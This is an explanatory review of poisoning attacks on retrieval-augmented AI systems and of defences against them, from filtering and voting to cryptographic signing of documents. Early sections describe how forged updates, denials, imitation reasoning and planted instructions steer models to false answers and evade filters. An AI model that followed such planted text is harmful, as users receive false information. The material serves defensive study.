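ToxicRAG succeeded between 61% and 91% of the time. In the same tests, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG succeeded between 55% and 77% of the time, and AuthChain between 53% and 83%. ToxicRAG had the highest success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, by up to 11 percentage points, and tied for the highest in the other.

These results are less reliable than the earlier ones. The four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (large models have hundreds of billions or more). Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. The collections were also small. For Natural Questions, the knowledge base held 100 planted documents and at most 127 genuine passages, so nearly half of it was false. For MS-MARCO, which was larger, with 9,139 genuine passages, ToxicRAG's success rate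 was only 61% to 63%.

### Forged updates

CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both plant forged updates, such as a notice that the carers' earnings limit has risen to £900. This gets round the attacker's main difficulty, which is that genuine documents contradict the false one. Genuine pages giving the limit as £200 would count against a bare claim that it is £900, but they are consistent with a notice of a rise, because old pages would naturally give the old figure. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by supplying the system with more correct material. PoisonedRAG's success rate with one text fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%.

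In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested a planted passage that presents the correct answer as a common misconception and gives a reason why earlier sources got it wrong. When they removed this denial and left only the false answer with its supporting details, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 17 percentage points across four models and three question sets. A denial that didn't mention the correct answer worked less well than one that did.

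The same pattern works on systems that don't retrieve plain text. In graph-based RAG, a language model first turns the documents into a network of facts, such as which person holds which post, and the system retrieves parts of that network. An isolated false statement tends to end up on the edge of the network, where the system seldom finds it. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by planting a timeline that begins with an invented earlier state of affairs, continues with the true fact and ends with the false one, dated to the day of the attack. The true fact links the false one to genuine material in the network.

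In tests on Microsoft's GraphRAG, in the search mode that looks for individual facts, KEPo succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 54% for CorruptRAG and 40% for PoisonedRAG. On another graph system, LightRAG, removing the linking events from KEPo's invented timeline lowered its success rate from 63% to 37% on one question set.

An operator can't solve the problem by making the model give less weight to updates, because operators use RAG largely so that new documents can override what the model learned in training. Benefit rates do change, usually every April. A genuine notice of a new limit would also mention the old figure, give a reason and cite an authority. A careful forger can match all of this, so the reliable differences are who issued the notice and when, and the model can't verify either from the text alone.

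### Whether stronger models resist

Most of these experiments used models that are now old, and a better model might recognise a false document. Early evidence on this came from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One was Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, and the other was a Qwen model trained to reason in the style of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

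| Attack | Ordinary model | R1-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted order to ignore the other documents | 65% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG | 58% | 51% |
| Imitation reasoning | 56% | 61% |

Reasoning halved the success rate of the planted order but made much less difference to the planted falsehood, probably because a plausible figure doesn't look out of place the way an order does.

The last row shows the attack that Song and colleagues devised in response. They collected examples of the target system's reasoning and noted its habits, such as going through the documents in turn, pausing to reconsider and then combining the findings. They then had a language model write planted documents in that style, ending in the false answer. They hypothesise that the model mistakes such a document for its own earlier reasoning. The attack beat PoisonedRAG by ten percentage points on the R1-style model, but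 the test used only 100 questions, so the lead could be partly chance. The researchers also tried R1-style models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and every attack worked less well as the models got larger.

If that trend had continued, the largest recent models would be fairly safe. Zhurekbay and colleagues' results from August 2026 show that they are not. They tested five attacks on eight models, with one planted document of up to 100 words each time. They used only questions that the system answered correctly when nobody had tampered with the knowledge base. The table gives the average success rate over the three question sets for five of the models:

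| Model | PoisonedRAG (one text) | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG | Planted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% | 37% |

All four larger models resisted a bare false assertion better than the small Mistral model did, but newer models were not always safer than older ones. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o to every attack in the table. GPT-5.5 resisted attacks that relied on assertion, authority or denial about as well as GPT-4o, or better, but was much more vulnerable to CorruptRAG's forged update. That attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 76% of the time on Natural Questions, 91% on HotpotQA and 69% on MS-MARCO. Developers want models to prefer recent information to what they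 learned in training, which may make them more vulnerable to forged updates, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

Planted instructions succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.2 in Zhurekbay and colleagues' test, while OpenAI reports that indirect injections succeeded less than 4% of the time against its GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5.6 is newer, and the attacks were also different. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' test, the planted text only told the model to give a particular answer to the user's question, and little about such an instruction looks suspicious.

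These rates may be too high, because the scoring program again counted a model as fooled whenever its reply contained the false answer, even if the reply gave both figures and warned the user that they conflicted. Newer models may give such replies more often than older ones. A forged update also encourages replies that give both figures, such as "it was £200 but is now reported as £900". The researchers didn't report a human check of the replies.

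The rates also vary between laboratories. Zhang and colleagues found that the rewritten version of CorruptRAG fooled GPT-4o between 85% and 89% of the time, while Zhurekbay and colleagues, using the same version and question sets, got between 36% and 57%. Part of the gap may be because Zhurekbay and colleagues left out questions that the system got wrong without an attack. Comparisons within one study are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

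### What the experiments assume

All these experiments start with the planted text already in the knowledge base. How realistic that is depends on who can add or edit documents there. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An attacker could plant a support ticket to the charity far more easily than a page in GOV.UK Chat.

The questions are mostly short and factual, with a single right answer, because these are easy to score. *One Shot Dominance* acknowledges that its attack might work differently on open-ended questions or ones that require reasoning. The prompts also favour the attacker. Zou and colleagues' prompt tells the model to answer concisely from the retrieved texts, which leaves little room to point out that two texts disagree. It also doesn't identify the source of each text, so the model can't give more weight to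 an official page.

Earlier conversation seems to make the attack less effective. When *One Shot Dominance* placed the target question after three rounds of related discussion, AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and by 17 to 20 percentage points on the other two datasets. The researchers suggest that the earlier discussion may have contained support for the correct answer.

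The attacker in these experiments also knows the target question in advance, though its exact wording matters little. When the researchers reworded the questions, AuthChain's success rate changed by no more than six percentage points in any test, and sometimes went up. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which relies on a copy of the question, lost 6 to 12 points. PoisonedRAG lost more against an AI agent that wrote its own search queries, succeeding 52% to 72% of the time.

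It is harder for a false document to change the answers to other questions on the same subject. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an attacker wants an assistant to say that we live in the 19th century. The template version of CorruptRAG can change the answer to "What century do we live in?", but the system still answers correctly if someone asks whether we are living in the 19th century. Zhang and colleagues designed the rewritten version to work on related questions like this one. Chen and colleagues link several timelines so that the false facts in them support one another. This raised KEPo's average success rate on GraphRAG by only about one percentage point, and the attacker still had to choose the questions beforehand.

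Some attacks don't need a list of target questions. Phantom's planted text takes effect whenever a question contains a chosen trigger word, and steers the model towards biased or harmful output. If the trigger were "carer", it could affect every question the charity receives about carers. However, *One Shot Dominance* classes Phantom as an attack that requires access to the system's internal workings, which outsiders rarely have. An older method plants strings of meaningless characters that the system retrieves for many kinds of question. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the system retrieved these strings almost every time but gave the attacker's answer no more than 3% of the time, because the strings contain no false answer for the model to repeat.

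An attacker who wants to spread one particular lie may not need such a wide reach. Carers who want to know how much they can earn will phrase the question in a limited number of ways, and the attacker can plant a document for each.

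## How far can filtering remove poisoned documents?

Once a false page about the carers' earnings limit is in the knowledge base, the charity can still try to catch it between retrieval and the model's answer. Most defences at this point judge a chunk by its content, looking for odd wording, suspicious similarity to other chunks or unusual activity inside the model. Others combine the chunks to limit how much influence a few of them can have, without trying to recognise the false one.

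### Odd wording

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σₙ log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁) )

If a language model gave every token in a text a one-in-20 chance, the text's perplexity would be 20. An attacker who adjusts a chunk word by word to match a question often ends up with gibberish, which has a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The operator can discard any chunk whose perplexity is above a threshold.

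Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*. It removed at least 99.6% of the chunks planted by PoisonedRAG (in the version that adjusts words) and all of Phantom's. But it caught only 21% to 62% of the chunks from Adversarial Decoding, an attack that uses a language model to choose words that read naturally. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexity ranges of clean and poisoned texts overlapped considerably.

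A simpler filter discards chunks that repeat the user's question, as those planted by the PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG attacks do. In tests reported in *CamoDocs*, the filter kept the success rates of both attacks, and of planted instructions, below 12%. It reduced accuracy only slightly, because genuine documents seldom contain the whole question, though a charity's wiki of common questions might. The CamoDocs attack doesn't copy the question, and it still succeeded 72% to 78% of the time on HotpotQA.

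Kim and colleagues' own method, GMTP, looks for words that are in a chunk only to get it retrieved. It calculates how strongly each token affects the similarity score between the chunk and the question, and selects up to ten of the most influential. It then hides these one at a time and uses a small language model, BERT, to estimate how likely each hidden token was. The chunk's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities. GMTP discards the chunk if its score is less than a tenth of the average for known relevant documents.

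These five words had an average probability of between 14% and 34% in genuine relevant documents, but under 0.1% in poisoned ones, even for Adversarial Decoding. GMTP removed almost all the poisoned chunks in the main tests, and PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 80% to 3.5%. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 59.5% to 56.5%. But GMTP requires access to the embedding model's internal calculations, which cloud services don't normally provide.

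Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on naturally written falsehoods, and acknowledge that it may struggle with them. They add that an attacker who doesn't optimise the text can't be sure the system will retrieve it. This is true but not very reassuring, because two existing attacks can get fluent text retrieved. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG does so by copying the question, and AuthChain by covering the subject thoroughly.

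### Suspicious clusters

An attacker who plants several documents for one question usually has a language model write them all to the same brief, so their embeddings are close together. TrustRAG's first stage therefore uses the K-means algorithm to divide the retrieved chunks into two groups, placing each chunk in the group with the nearest average. It then discards a group whose embeddings are suspiciously close together. It also compares the wording within the group, to avoid discarding genuine chunks that were grouped with a single planted one.

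In the second stage, the model writes what it already knows about the question and compares this with the remaining chunks. It groups the sources that agree, discards those that conflict and chooses the most reliable answer. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on PoisonedRAG's success rate, using Llama-3.1-8B and Natural Questions. A poison rate of 20% means one planted document.

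| Poison rate | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little about a single poisoned document, because one document can't form a cluster. The second stage makes up for this by relying on what the model learned in training. At a poison rate of 100%, the full system still answered 83% of the questions correctly, and most of those answers must have come from training. That works for well-known facts from Wikipedia, but it wouldn't work for this year's benefit rates or the charity's office hours, which are the sort of thing people build RAG systems to look up.

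*CamoDocs* measured the problem with NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that no model could have learned about. With no attack, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, close to the 3% measured without any documents. Changing the filter's threshold never raised accuracy above 13%. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer many questions from memory, accuracy fell only from 49% to 44%, so a test on familiar questions can hide most of the damage.

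Other clustering defences try to make better use of the same signal. *GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves extra chunks and removes duplicates before it looks for dense groups. The choice of algorithm also matters. In one test in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), PoisonedRAG-style attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 3%, 10% or 32% of the time, depending on which of three standard clustering algorithms the defence used.

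Attackers can get around clustering by planting a single document or by making several documents less alike. CamoDocs takes the second approach, mixing false passages with harmless text and spreading the embeddings apart. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, it succeeded against TrustRAG 29% of the time, compared with 8% for PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG succeeded 30% of the time with a single document, but only 8% of the time when the researchers planted ten per question.

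### Activity inside the model

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) instead examines the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a prompt. It records them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. A small neural network, trained on examples of correct and poisoned answers, then compares the recording with 100 labelled examples and gives it the label of the nearest one.

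Across three question sets and five models, RevPRAG detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It worked about as well when only one of five retrieved chunks was poisoned. The check took about two milliseconds.

These detection rates are high, but when attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 of the charity's next 10,000 answers are poisoned. A detector that catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones. The charity would also have to run its own model, since companies that sell access to theirs don't usually reveal activations. The tests used small models that are now old, and none of the three attacks was designed to evade RevPRAG. An attacker who could run the same model might be able to search for false documents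 that produce normal-looking activations.

### Limiting the damage by voting

In an ordinary RAG system, the retrieved chunks share a prompt, so one malicious chunk can affect how the model processes all the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately for each chunk, or each small group of chunks, with the others left out of the prompt. Software then combines the answers.

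The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, which works for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the charity's assistant retrieves ten chunks about the carers' earnings limit, and one is a poisoned chunk that has displaced the lowest-ranked genuine one. Of the nine genuine chunks, six give the limit as £200, one old leaflet gives £180, and two give no figure, so they aren't counted. The correct figure leads by five votes. Whatever the attacker writes in the poisoned chunk, including instructions to the model, it can add only one vote to a rival figure, so the answer is still £200.

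In general, if *k*′ chunks are poisoned, the leading answer among the remaining genuine chunks is safe when:

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > *k*′

If six of the ten chunks are poisoned, the false figure wins by six votes to four, even if all four genuine chunks give £200. With ten chunks, the guarantee can cover at most four poisoned ones, and only if at least five of the six genuine chunks give the right answer and none gives a wrong one.

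Most answers are free text, so RobustRAG needs a way to count "£200" and "the limit is £200 a week" as votes for the same answer. One version extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear in at least min(0.2*n*, 3) answers, where *n* is the number of chunks that produced an answer. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords alone. With one poisoned chunk in the example, *n* is 8 and the threshold is 1.6, so RobustRAG keeps £200 and discards £180 and £900. With six poisoned chunks, *n* is 10 and the threshold is 2, so it keeps both £200 and £900, and the model has to choose between them.

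A second version combines the answers as the model writes them. At each step, it adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token across the separate prompts. No probability can exceed 1, so a single chunk can't change the total much.

Xiang and colleagues used these limits to calculate certified accuracy, the share of test questions that RobustRAG is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the attacker writes in a given number of chunks. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. With one of ten chunks poisoned, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short-answer questions. Without an attack, accuracy was 78% to 81% on multiple-choice questions and 53% to 71% on short-answer questions. Certified accuracy fell to zero with five poisoned chunks.

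The certified figures are worst cases, and real attacks did less damage. With one poisoned chunk, PoisonedRAG and planted instructions succeeded at most 15% of the time. But the standard PoisonedRAG attack uses five poisoned chunks. When Kim and colleagues ran it against RobustRAG with ten chunks retrieved, it succeeded 54% of the time on Natural Questions and 86% on HotpotQA.

Voting has two other drawbacks for the charity. Some questions need information from several documents, as when GOV.UK Chat draws on three departments for an answer, and a model that sees one chunk at a time can't combine it. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. Voting also favours old information, because a vote that blocks a forged update will block a genuine one too. If the department really does raise the limit to £210, and the knowledge base holds one page with the new figure and six leaflets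 with the old one, the vote will return £200.

### Two newer versions

RobustRAG needs the model to answer many times. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *RAGSentinel* by using a separate, smaller model to choose the chunks, so that the main model runs only once. The smaller model processes the question alone, then the question with each chunk in turn, and RAGSentinel records how each chunk changes its internal state. After subtracting the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, each chunk is left with a list of numbers, *z*ᵢ. RAGSentinel finds their geometric median, the point *c* with the smallest total distance to all of them:

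*c* = the *x* that minimises Σᵢ ‖*x* − *z*ᵢ‖

Extreme values can shift an average a long way, but they affect a geometric median much less as long as they are in the minority. RAGSentinel discards chunks that are far from the geometric median *c* and from their nearest neighbours, and passes at most half of the retrieved chunks to the model. The model receives these chunks together, so it can still combine them.

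With one of ten chunks poisoned, RAGSentinel kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every test, across three attacks, three small models and three question sets. It was about three times as fast as RobustRAG, but it lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points when there was no attack.

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel will remove every poisoned chunk if fewer than half the chunks are poisoned and the poisoned ones are far enough from the genuine ones in the smaller model's internal state. The second condition is harder to rely on, and they don't claim that every false document meets it. In practice, once four or five of the ten chunks were poisoned, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

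Quan and colleagues also tested three attacks in which the attacker knew how RAGSentinel worked and chose documents to get past particular steps. Success rates rose, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA, but stayed low. This attacker couldn't query the smaller model. But the default model, BGE-M3, is free to download, so a real attacker could guess that it was being used and test documents on it first. They describe that case as an open problem.

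*PRA-RAG*, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), applies the majority principle to combinations of chunks. It retrieves *K* chunks, forms every possible subset of *n* of them and embeds each subset. It then finds the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of these embeddings, and gives the model a weighted average of that subset's chunks. For this to work, subsets with no poisoned chunks must be in the majority. If ε chunks are poisoned, that means:

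C(*K* − ε, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*)

where C(*K*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* chunks from *K*. Take ten chunks in subsets of three, which makes 120 subsets. One poisoned chunk leaves 84 clean subsets, comfortably more than half. Two leave only 56, and the condition fails. Larger subsets give the model more material but make the defence easier to overwhelm.

Attacks on PRA-RAG succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time across six models, including GPT-5-mini, and CorruptRAG's forged updates succeeded at most 6% of the time. PRA-RAG also took less than a quarter of RobustRAG's time per question. But its guarantee is weaker, because Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far poisoned chunks can move the combined embedding, not that the answer will be right. They also leave prompt injection out of scope.

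### Many attacks against many defences

Each of these defences looks good in its inventors' tests. *CamoDocs* offers a broader comparison, running several attacks against seven defences with the same questions. The table gives the attack success rates on HotpotQA with GPT-5.4-mini as the model:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Planted order | CorruptRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard chunks that repeat the question | 9% | 6% | 6% | 76% |
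| Divide-and-Vote (answer from separate groups, then vote) | 60% | 15% | 15% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | 52% | 25% | 32% | 61% |
| Isolation Forest (a general test for outliers) | 62% | 62% | 56% | 76% |
| Language model as filter | 63% | 38% | 75% | 70% |
| Re-ranking by relevance | 61% | 71% | 82% | 57% |
| TrustRAG | 6% | 15% | 19% | 24% |

PoisonedRAG and CamoDocs planted ten documents per question, while the other two attacks planted one, which explains much of why their results against voting differed. The language model was better at spotting planted instructions than at spotting CorruptRAG's false updates. Re-ranking helped little because the planted documents were highly relevant to the question.

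TrustRAG had the best results overall, but it also caused the damage on NeoQA. The simple check for repeated questions was the best defence against planted instructions and CorruptRAG, and nearly as good as TrustRAG against PoisonedRAG. It was among the worst against CamoDocs, an attack designed to avoid it. An operator could combine the two, but would still have TrustRAG's losses on unfamiliar facts.

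The inventors of one of the attacks made this comparison, and their attack does best on HotpotQA. With the three open models they tested, its average success rate across the seven defences was 61% to 63% on HotpotQA, 32% to 35% on Natural Questions and 25% to 26% on MS-MARCO. The scoring is fairly reliable, because the language model that judged whether each attack had succeeded agreed with human judges 93% of the time.

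### Checking origin instead of content

Every content filter relies on some difference between poisoned and honest text, and attackers can try to remove that difference because they write the poisoned text. They responded to filters that looked for gibberish by writing fluently, and to filters that looked for clusters by spreading their documents out.

A forged update may have the same wording as a genuine one. Suppose an attacker posts a notice today that the carers' limit has risen to £900, and some years from now the department raises it to that amount. The two notices could be identical apart from the date, so a filter that checks only the wording would have to accept both or reject both.

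The two notices differ in who issued them, and the main argument for signing is that software can check this without judging the content. If the department signs its notices, a forger without the private key can't produce a valid signature, however good the writing is. Adding more copies doesn't help either, because a thousand unsigned pages carry no more authority than one. Quan and colleagues similarly advise operators to combine RAGSentinel with controls on who can add documents.

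A valid signature shows who published a document, but not whether its contents are true. If an official types £2,000 instead of £200, the department's signature on the page will still be valid. A volunteer's unsigned note that the local office closes at four on Fridays may be correct, but an assistant that read only signed documents would miss it. Checking origin replaces a judgement about each chunk with a judgement about each publisher. The charity has to decide whether to believe that publisher on the subject, which is much easier for a tax authority writing about tax than for a supplier's table or a stranger's support ticket.

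## How would documents be signed and checked?

Six government agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand have recommended signing the data that AI systems use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) led the release of their joint guidance, *AI Data Security*, in May 2025. The guidance recommends that organisations sign original data and that anyone who later revises the data sign the revision. It also recommends hashes to detect changes in storage or transit, a signature on each dataset at ingestion, and a signed ledger of changes where people can add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed.

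The title refers to data used to "train and operate" AI systems, but the item on signatures mentions only datasets that affect a model's parameters, such as training and fine-tuning data. Researchers have since worked out how to sign documents in a knowledge base too.

Proposals for signing documents borrow much of their design from software supply chains. Developers build programs from components that other people publish, and attackers have slipped malicious code into those components, so the industry now records who made each one and how. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes the main schemes. Sigstore attaches a signature to published software and links that signature to an identity in a public log. In-toto adds a signed statement for each step of production, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) ranks the guarantees that such records give. C2PA, from the Coalition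 for Content Provenance and Authenticity, similarly provides signed records of the capture device and later edits for images, video and audio.

People usually install a software package whole, so one signature check covers everything that runs. By contrast, a RAG system strips out a document's formatting, cuts up the text and shows the model a few pieces. The model therefore doesn't read the same bytes that the publisher signed, and much of the design work goes into linking those pieces to the signed document.

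### What signing is meant to stop

Signing is meant to stop people who can write to the knowledge base, or to a source it loads from, but don't hold a trusted private key. They might add a forged page, edit the charity's copy or alter the page on the department's server, but in each case the £900 page will lack a valid signature from the department.

The charity's loader probably has some protection already, because most websites use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and lets the loader check that it has reached the right domain. But HTTPS protects the page only while it is being sent, so it doesn't help if someone has already changed the page on the server or later changes the charity's copy.

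HTTPS also doesn't help if the domain has a new owner. The NSA guidance describes attackers buying expired domains that a published dataset still points to, for as little as $60 in one case. The example concerns training data, but a charity that loads pages from a small advice site could be attacked the same way after the site closes. The buyer can obtain a valid HTTPS certificate for the domain but doesn't get the old owner's signing key.

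### From the department's page to the model's prompt

First, the publisher and the operator agree on exactly which text to sign, because changing any byte changes the hash. The "£" in £200, for example, takes two bytes in one common text encoding and one byte in an older one. A web page may also include a cookie notice or today's date, which would give it a new hash every day. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) deal with this by hashing the exact bytes of each chunk in a fixed encoding, without cleaning up the text first. If the publisher and the operator don't agree on the text, genuine pages will fail the check, and staff may well turn it off.

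Publishers have to decide whether to sign the original file, the plain text that the model will read, or both. A signature on a PDF shows that the file is intact, but it doesn't cover the text that a loader extracts, which can include hidden text or omit visible text. A department that wanted to help RAG operators could publish a plain-text version beside the PDF and sign both.

Next, the department's software hashes the text and puts the hash in a short record with the source, the document's name, its version and the time. It then signs the record:

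*h* = SHA-256(text)

record = (source, document name, version, time, *h*)

σ = Sign(private key, record)

The hash ties the record to one text. Without it, an attacker could attach a genuine signed record to any page. The other fields prevent subtler substitutions. If the signature covered only the hash, an attacker could pass off the department's genuine page on a different benefit as its page on carers. If the signature left out the version and time, an attacker could pass off last year's page as this year's. Signing a date doesn't fully solve this problem.

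The fields also need an unambiguous layout. If the software ran them together, version 1 dated 12 April and version 11 dated 2 April would both become "112 April", and the same signature would be valid for both. *MemLineage* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents' memories, therefore puts each entry into a standard encoding and signs every field except the signature itself.

The charity's software checks the page when it arrives. It looks up the department's public key, checks the signature on the record, hashes the text it received and compares the result with *h*:

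accept if Verify(public key, record, σ) succeeds and SHA-256(received text) = *h*

The charity needs both to check documents at ingestion and to recompute each chunk's hash. Kapelinski and Kreutz point out that if someone moves a signed record to a different chunk, the signature still verifies because the record itself is unchanged. Only recomputing the hash reveals the switch. If the charity doesn't check at ingestion, a forged page gets into the knowledge base, and any record the charity then signs will describe the forgery as a document it accepted.

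This check depends on the charity's list of trusted keys. The NSA guidance suggests using certificate authorities, organisations that confirm who owns each key. *MemLineage* keeps a registry of public keys on the machine that runs the agent. Either way, an attacker who can add a key to the list can sign any document and have it pass every check, so the charity has to guard the list at least as carefully as the documents. The charity should also record which subjects each key is trusted for, so that a tax authority's key isn't accepted for a page on bus passes.

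The software checks again when it retrieves a chunk, just before the text goes into the prompt. This catches changes made inside the knowledge base since ingestion, such as a database administrator changing £200 to £900. *MemLineage* does this for every entry in an agent's memory, looking up the writer's key and dropping the entry if the signature fails. That would stop someone from editing the charity assistant's saved notes directly, but a user could still talk the assistant into saving a false note, which would pass the check because the assistant would sign it itself.

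The charity must also decide what to do with text that fails the signature check, and it should treat a broken signature differently from a missing one. A broken signature means that something has changed, perhaps innocently, so the software should refuse the page or set it aside for staff to inspect. But a volunteer's note about office hours has no signature because nobody expected one, and refusing it would lose useful information.

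If the system accepts unsigned text, an attacker who edits a signed page can delete the signature and pass the page off as an ordinary unsigned one. The charity therefore needs a rule about which sources must be signed, and software to enforce it. For example, it could allow unsigned notes on office hours but require the department's signature on anything about benefit rates. The system could instead pass unsigned text to the model with a warning label, but the protection would then depend on how the model responds to the label.

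### Who should sign

So far the department has done the signing, but in most of the RAG systems that researchers have built, the operator does it. Kapelinski and Kreutz's software sits between the loader and the database. For each chunk, it signs a provenance record containing the web address, the name of the party that supplied the content, the hash, the time of admission and the results of any detectors run on the text. The operator can start doing this now, without any publisher's cooperation.

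However, an operator's signature covers a document only as it arrived, so it can't reveal a change made at the source. A publisher's signature also covers the journey from the department to the charity's loader. The two work best together, with the department's signature used to control which documents get in and the charity's record covering what happens to them afterwards.

An operator who only wants to check its own records can use a cheaper tool called HMAC (hash-based message authentication code). It mixes a secret key into the hash, so that only someone with the key can compute the right code for a given text. Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, store such a code with each public chunk:

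code = HMAC(system key, embedding and chunk)

When a user's session is set up, the system recomputes the codes. If one doesn't match, the system treats the entry as tampered with and rolls it back. The security proof assumes that the keys are kept in protected hardware, out of reach of an attacker who can read the database.

HMAC's drawback is that the same key makes and checks the code. Within one charity this may not matter much. But if the department used HMAC for its guidance, it would have to give the key to every charity or outside auditor that wanted to check a page, and any of them could then forge a page that the others would accept. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the key used to check a signature can't be used to make one.

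| | Publisher's signature | Operator's signature | Operator's HMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects changes since | The department issued the page | The charity admitted the page | The charity admitted the page |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the department's public key | Anyone with the charity's public key | Anyone with the secret key |
| Who can forge it | Anyone with the department's private key | Anyone with the charity's private key | Anyone who can check it |
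| What it needs | A publisher that signs | Only the operator | Only the operator |

HMAC is also much faster to compute than a public-key signature, which could matter for an agent that writes to its memory constantly. *MemLineage* suggests using HMAC for individual entries and signing them in batches, but leaves this for future work.

The prototypes use current signature schemes, usually Ed25519, whose signatures are only 64 bytes long. The NSA guidance calls for quantum-resistant signatures, but Ed25519 isn't quantum-resistant, because a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key. A quantum-resistant replacement, ML-DSA, became a US standard in 2024, but its shortest signatures are 2,420 bytes long. The extra size hardly matters for one document, but signing a million chunks separately would add about 2.4 GB, compared with 64 MB for Ed25519.

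### From documents to chunks

A signature on a whole document doesn't directly protect the chunks that the model reads. Suppose the department signs a 40-page guide and the charity's system retrieves one paragraph from it. The paragraph's hash has no visible relation to the guide's, so the software would have to fetch the whole guide, verify it, and confirm that the paragraph appears in it. It would have to do this for every chunk and every question.

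The signer could sign each chunk separately, as Kapelinski and Kreutz do. But this takes a signature for every chunk, and separate signatures don't show whether a chunk is missing. If one page of the guide gives a £200 earnings limit for carers and the next page exempts some of them, an attacker could delete the exemption and every remaining signature would still be valid.

A Merkle tree lets one signature cover any number of chunks, while software can still check each one separately. The signer hashes each chunk, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, remains. The signer signs only the root.

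Suppose the department's page has four chunks. To keep the sums short, this example uses made-up hashes of two digits:

| Chunk | Subject | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| *c*₁ | Who can claim | 41 |
| *c*₂ | The £200 earnings limit | 17 |
| *c*₃ | Which expenses to deduct | 88 |
| *c*₄ | How to report a change | 05 |

To combine a hash *a* on the left with a hash *b* on the right, take the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b*. The tree then works out as follows:

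- *c*₁ and *c*₂ together: 3 × 41 + 7 × 17 = 242, which gives 42
- *c*₃ and *c*₄ together: 3 × 88 + 7 × 5 = 299, which gives 99
- the root: 3 × 42 + 7 × 99 = 819, which gives 19

The department signs the root, 19.

When the carer asks about earnings, the system retrieves *c*₂. To check it, the software needs the signed root and two other hashes: 41, from the neighbouring chunk, and 99, from the other half of the tree. These two hashes are the Merkle proof for *c*₂. The software hashes the retrieved chunk and gets 17, combines 41 and 17 to get 42, and combines 42 and 99 to get 19. This matches the signed root, so the chunk is genuine. The software doesn't have to read the other three chunks.

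Suppose someone has changed £200 to £900 in the database, and the altered chunk's hash is 63. Combining 41 and 63 gives 64, and combining 64 and 99 gives 85. The signed root is 19, so the software rejects the chunk. An attacker could easily find false neighbouring hashes that produce 19 with this toy formula, but nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256.

In a collection of *N* chunks, the proof for each chunk contains about log₂ *N* hashes, rounded up, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes. With four chunks, a proof needs two hashes, or 64 bytes. With a million chunks, it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Doubling the collection to two million adds one more hash. If the system retrieves five chunks per question from a collection of either size, it handles about 3 kilobytes of proofs.

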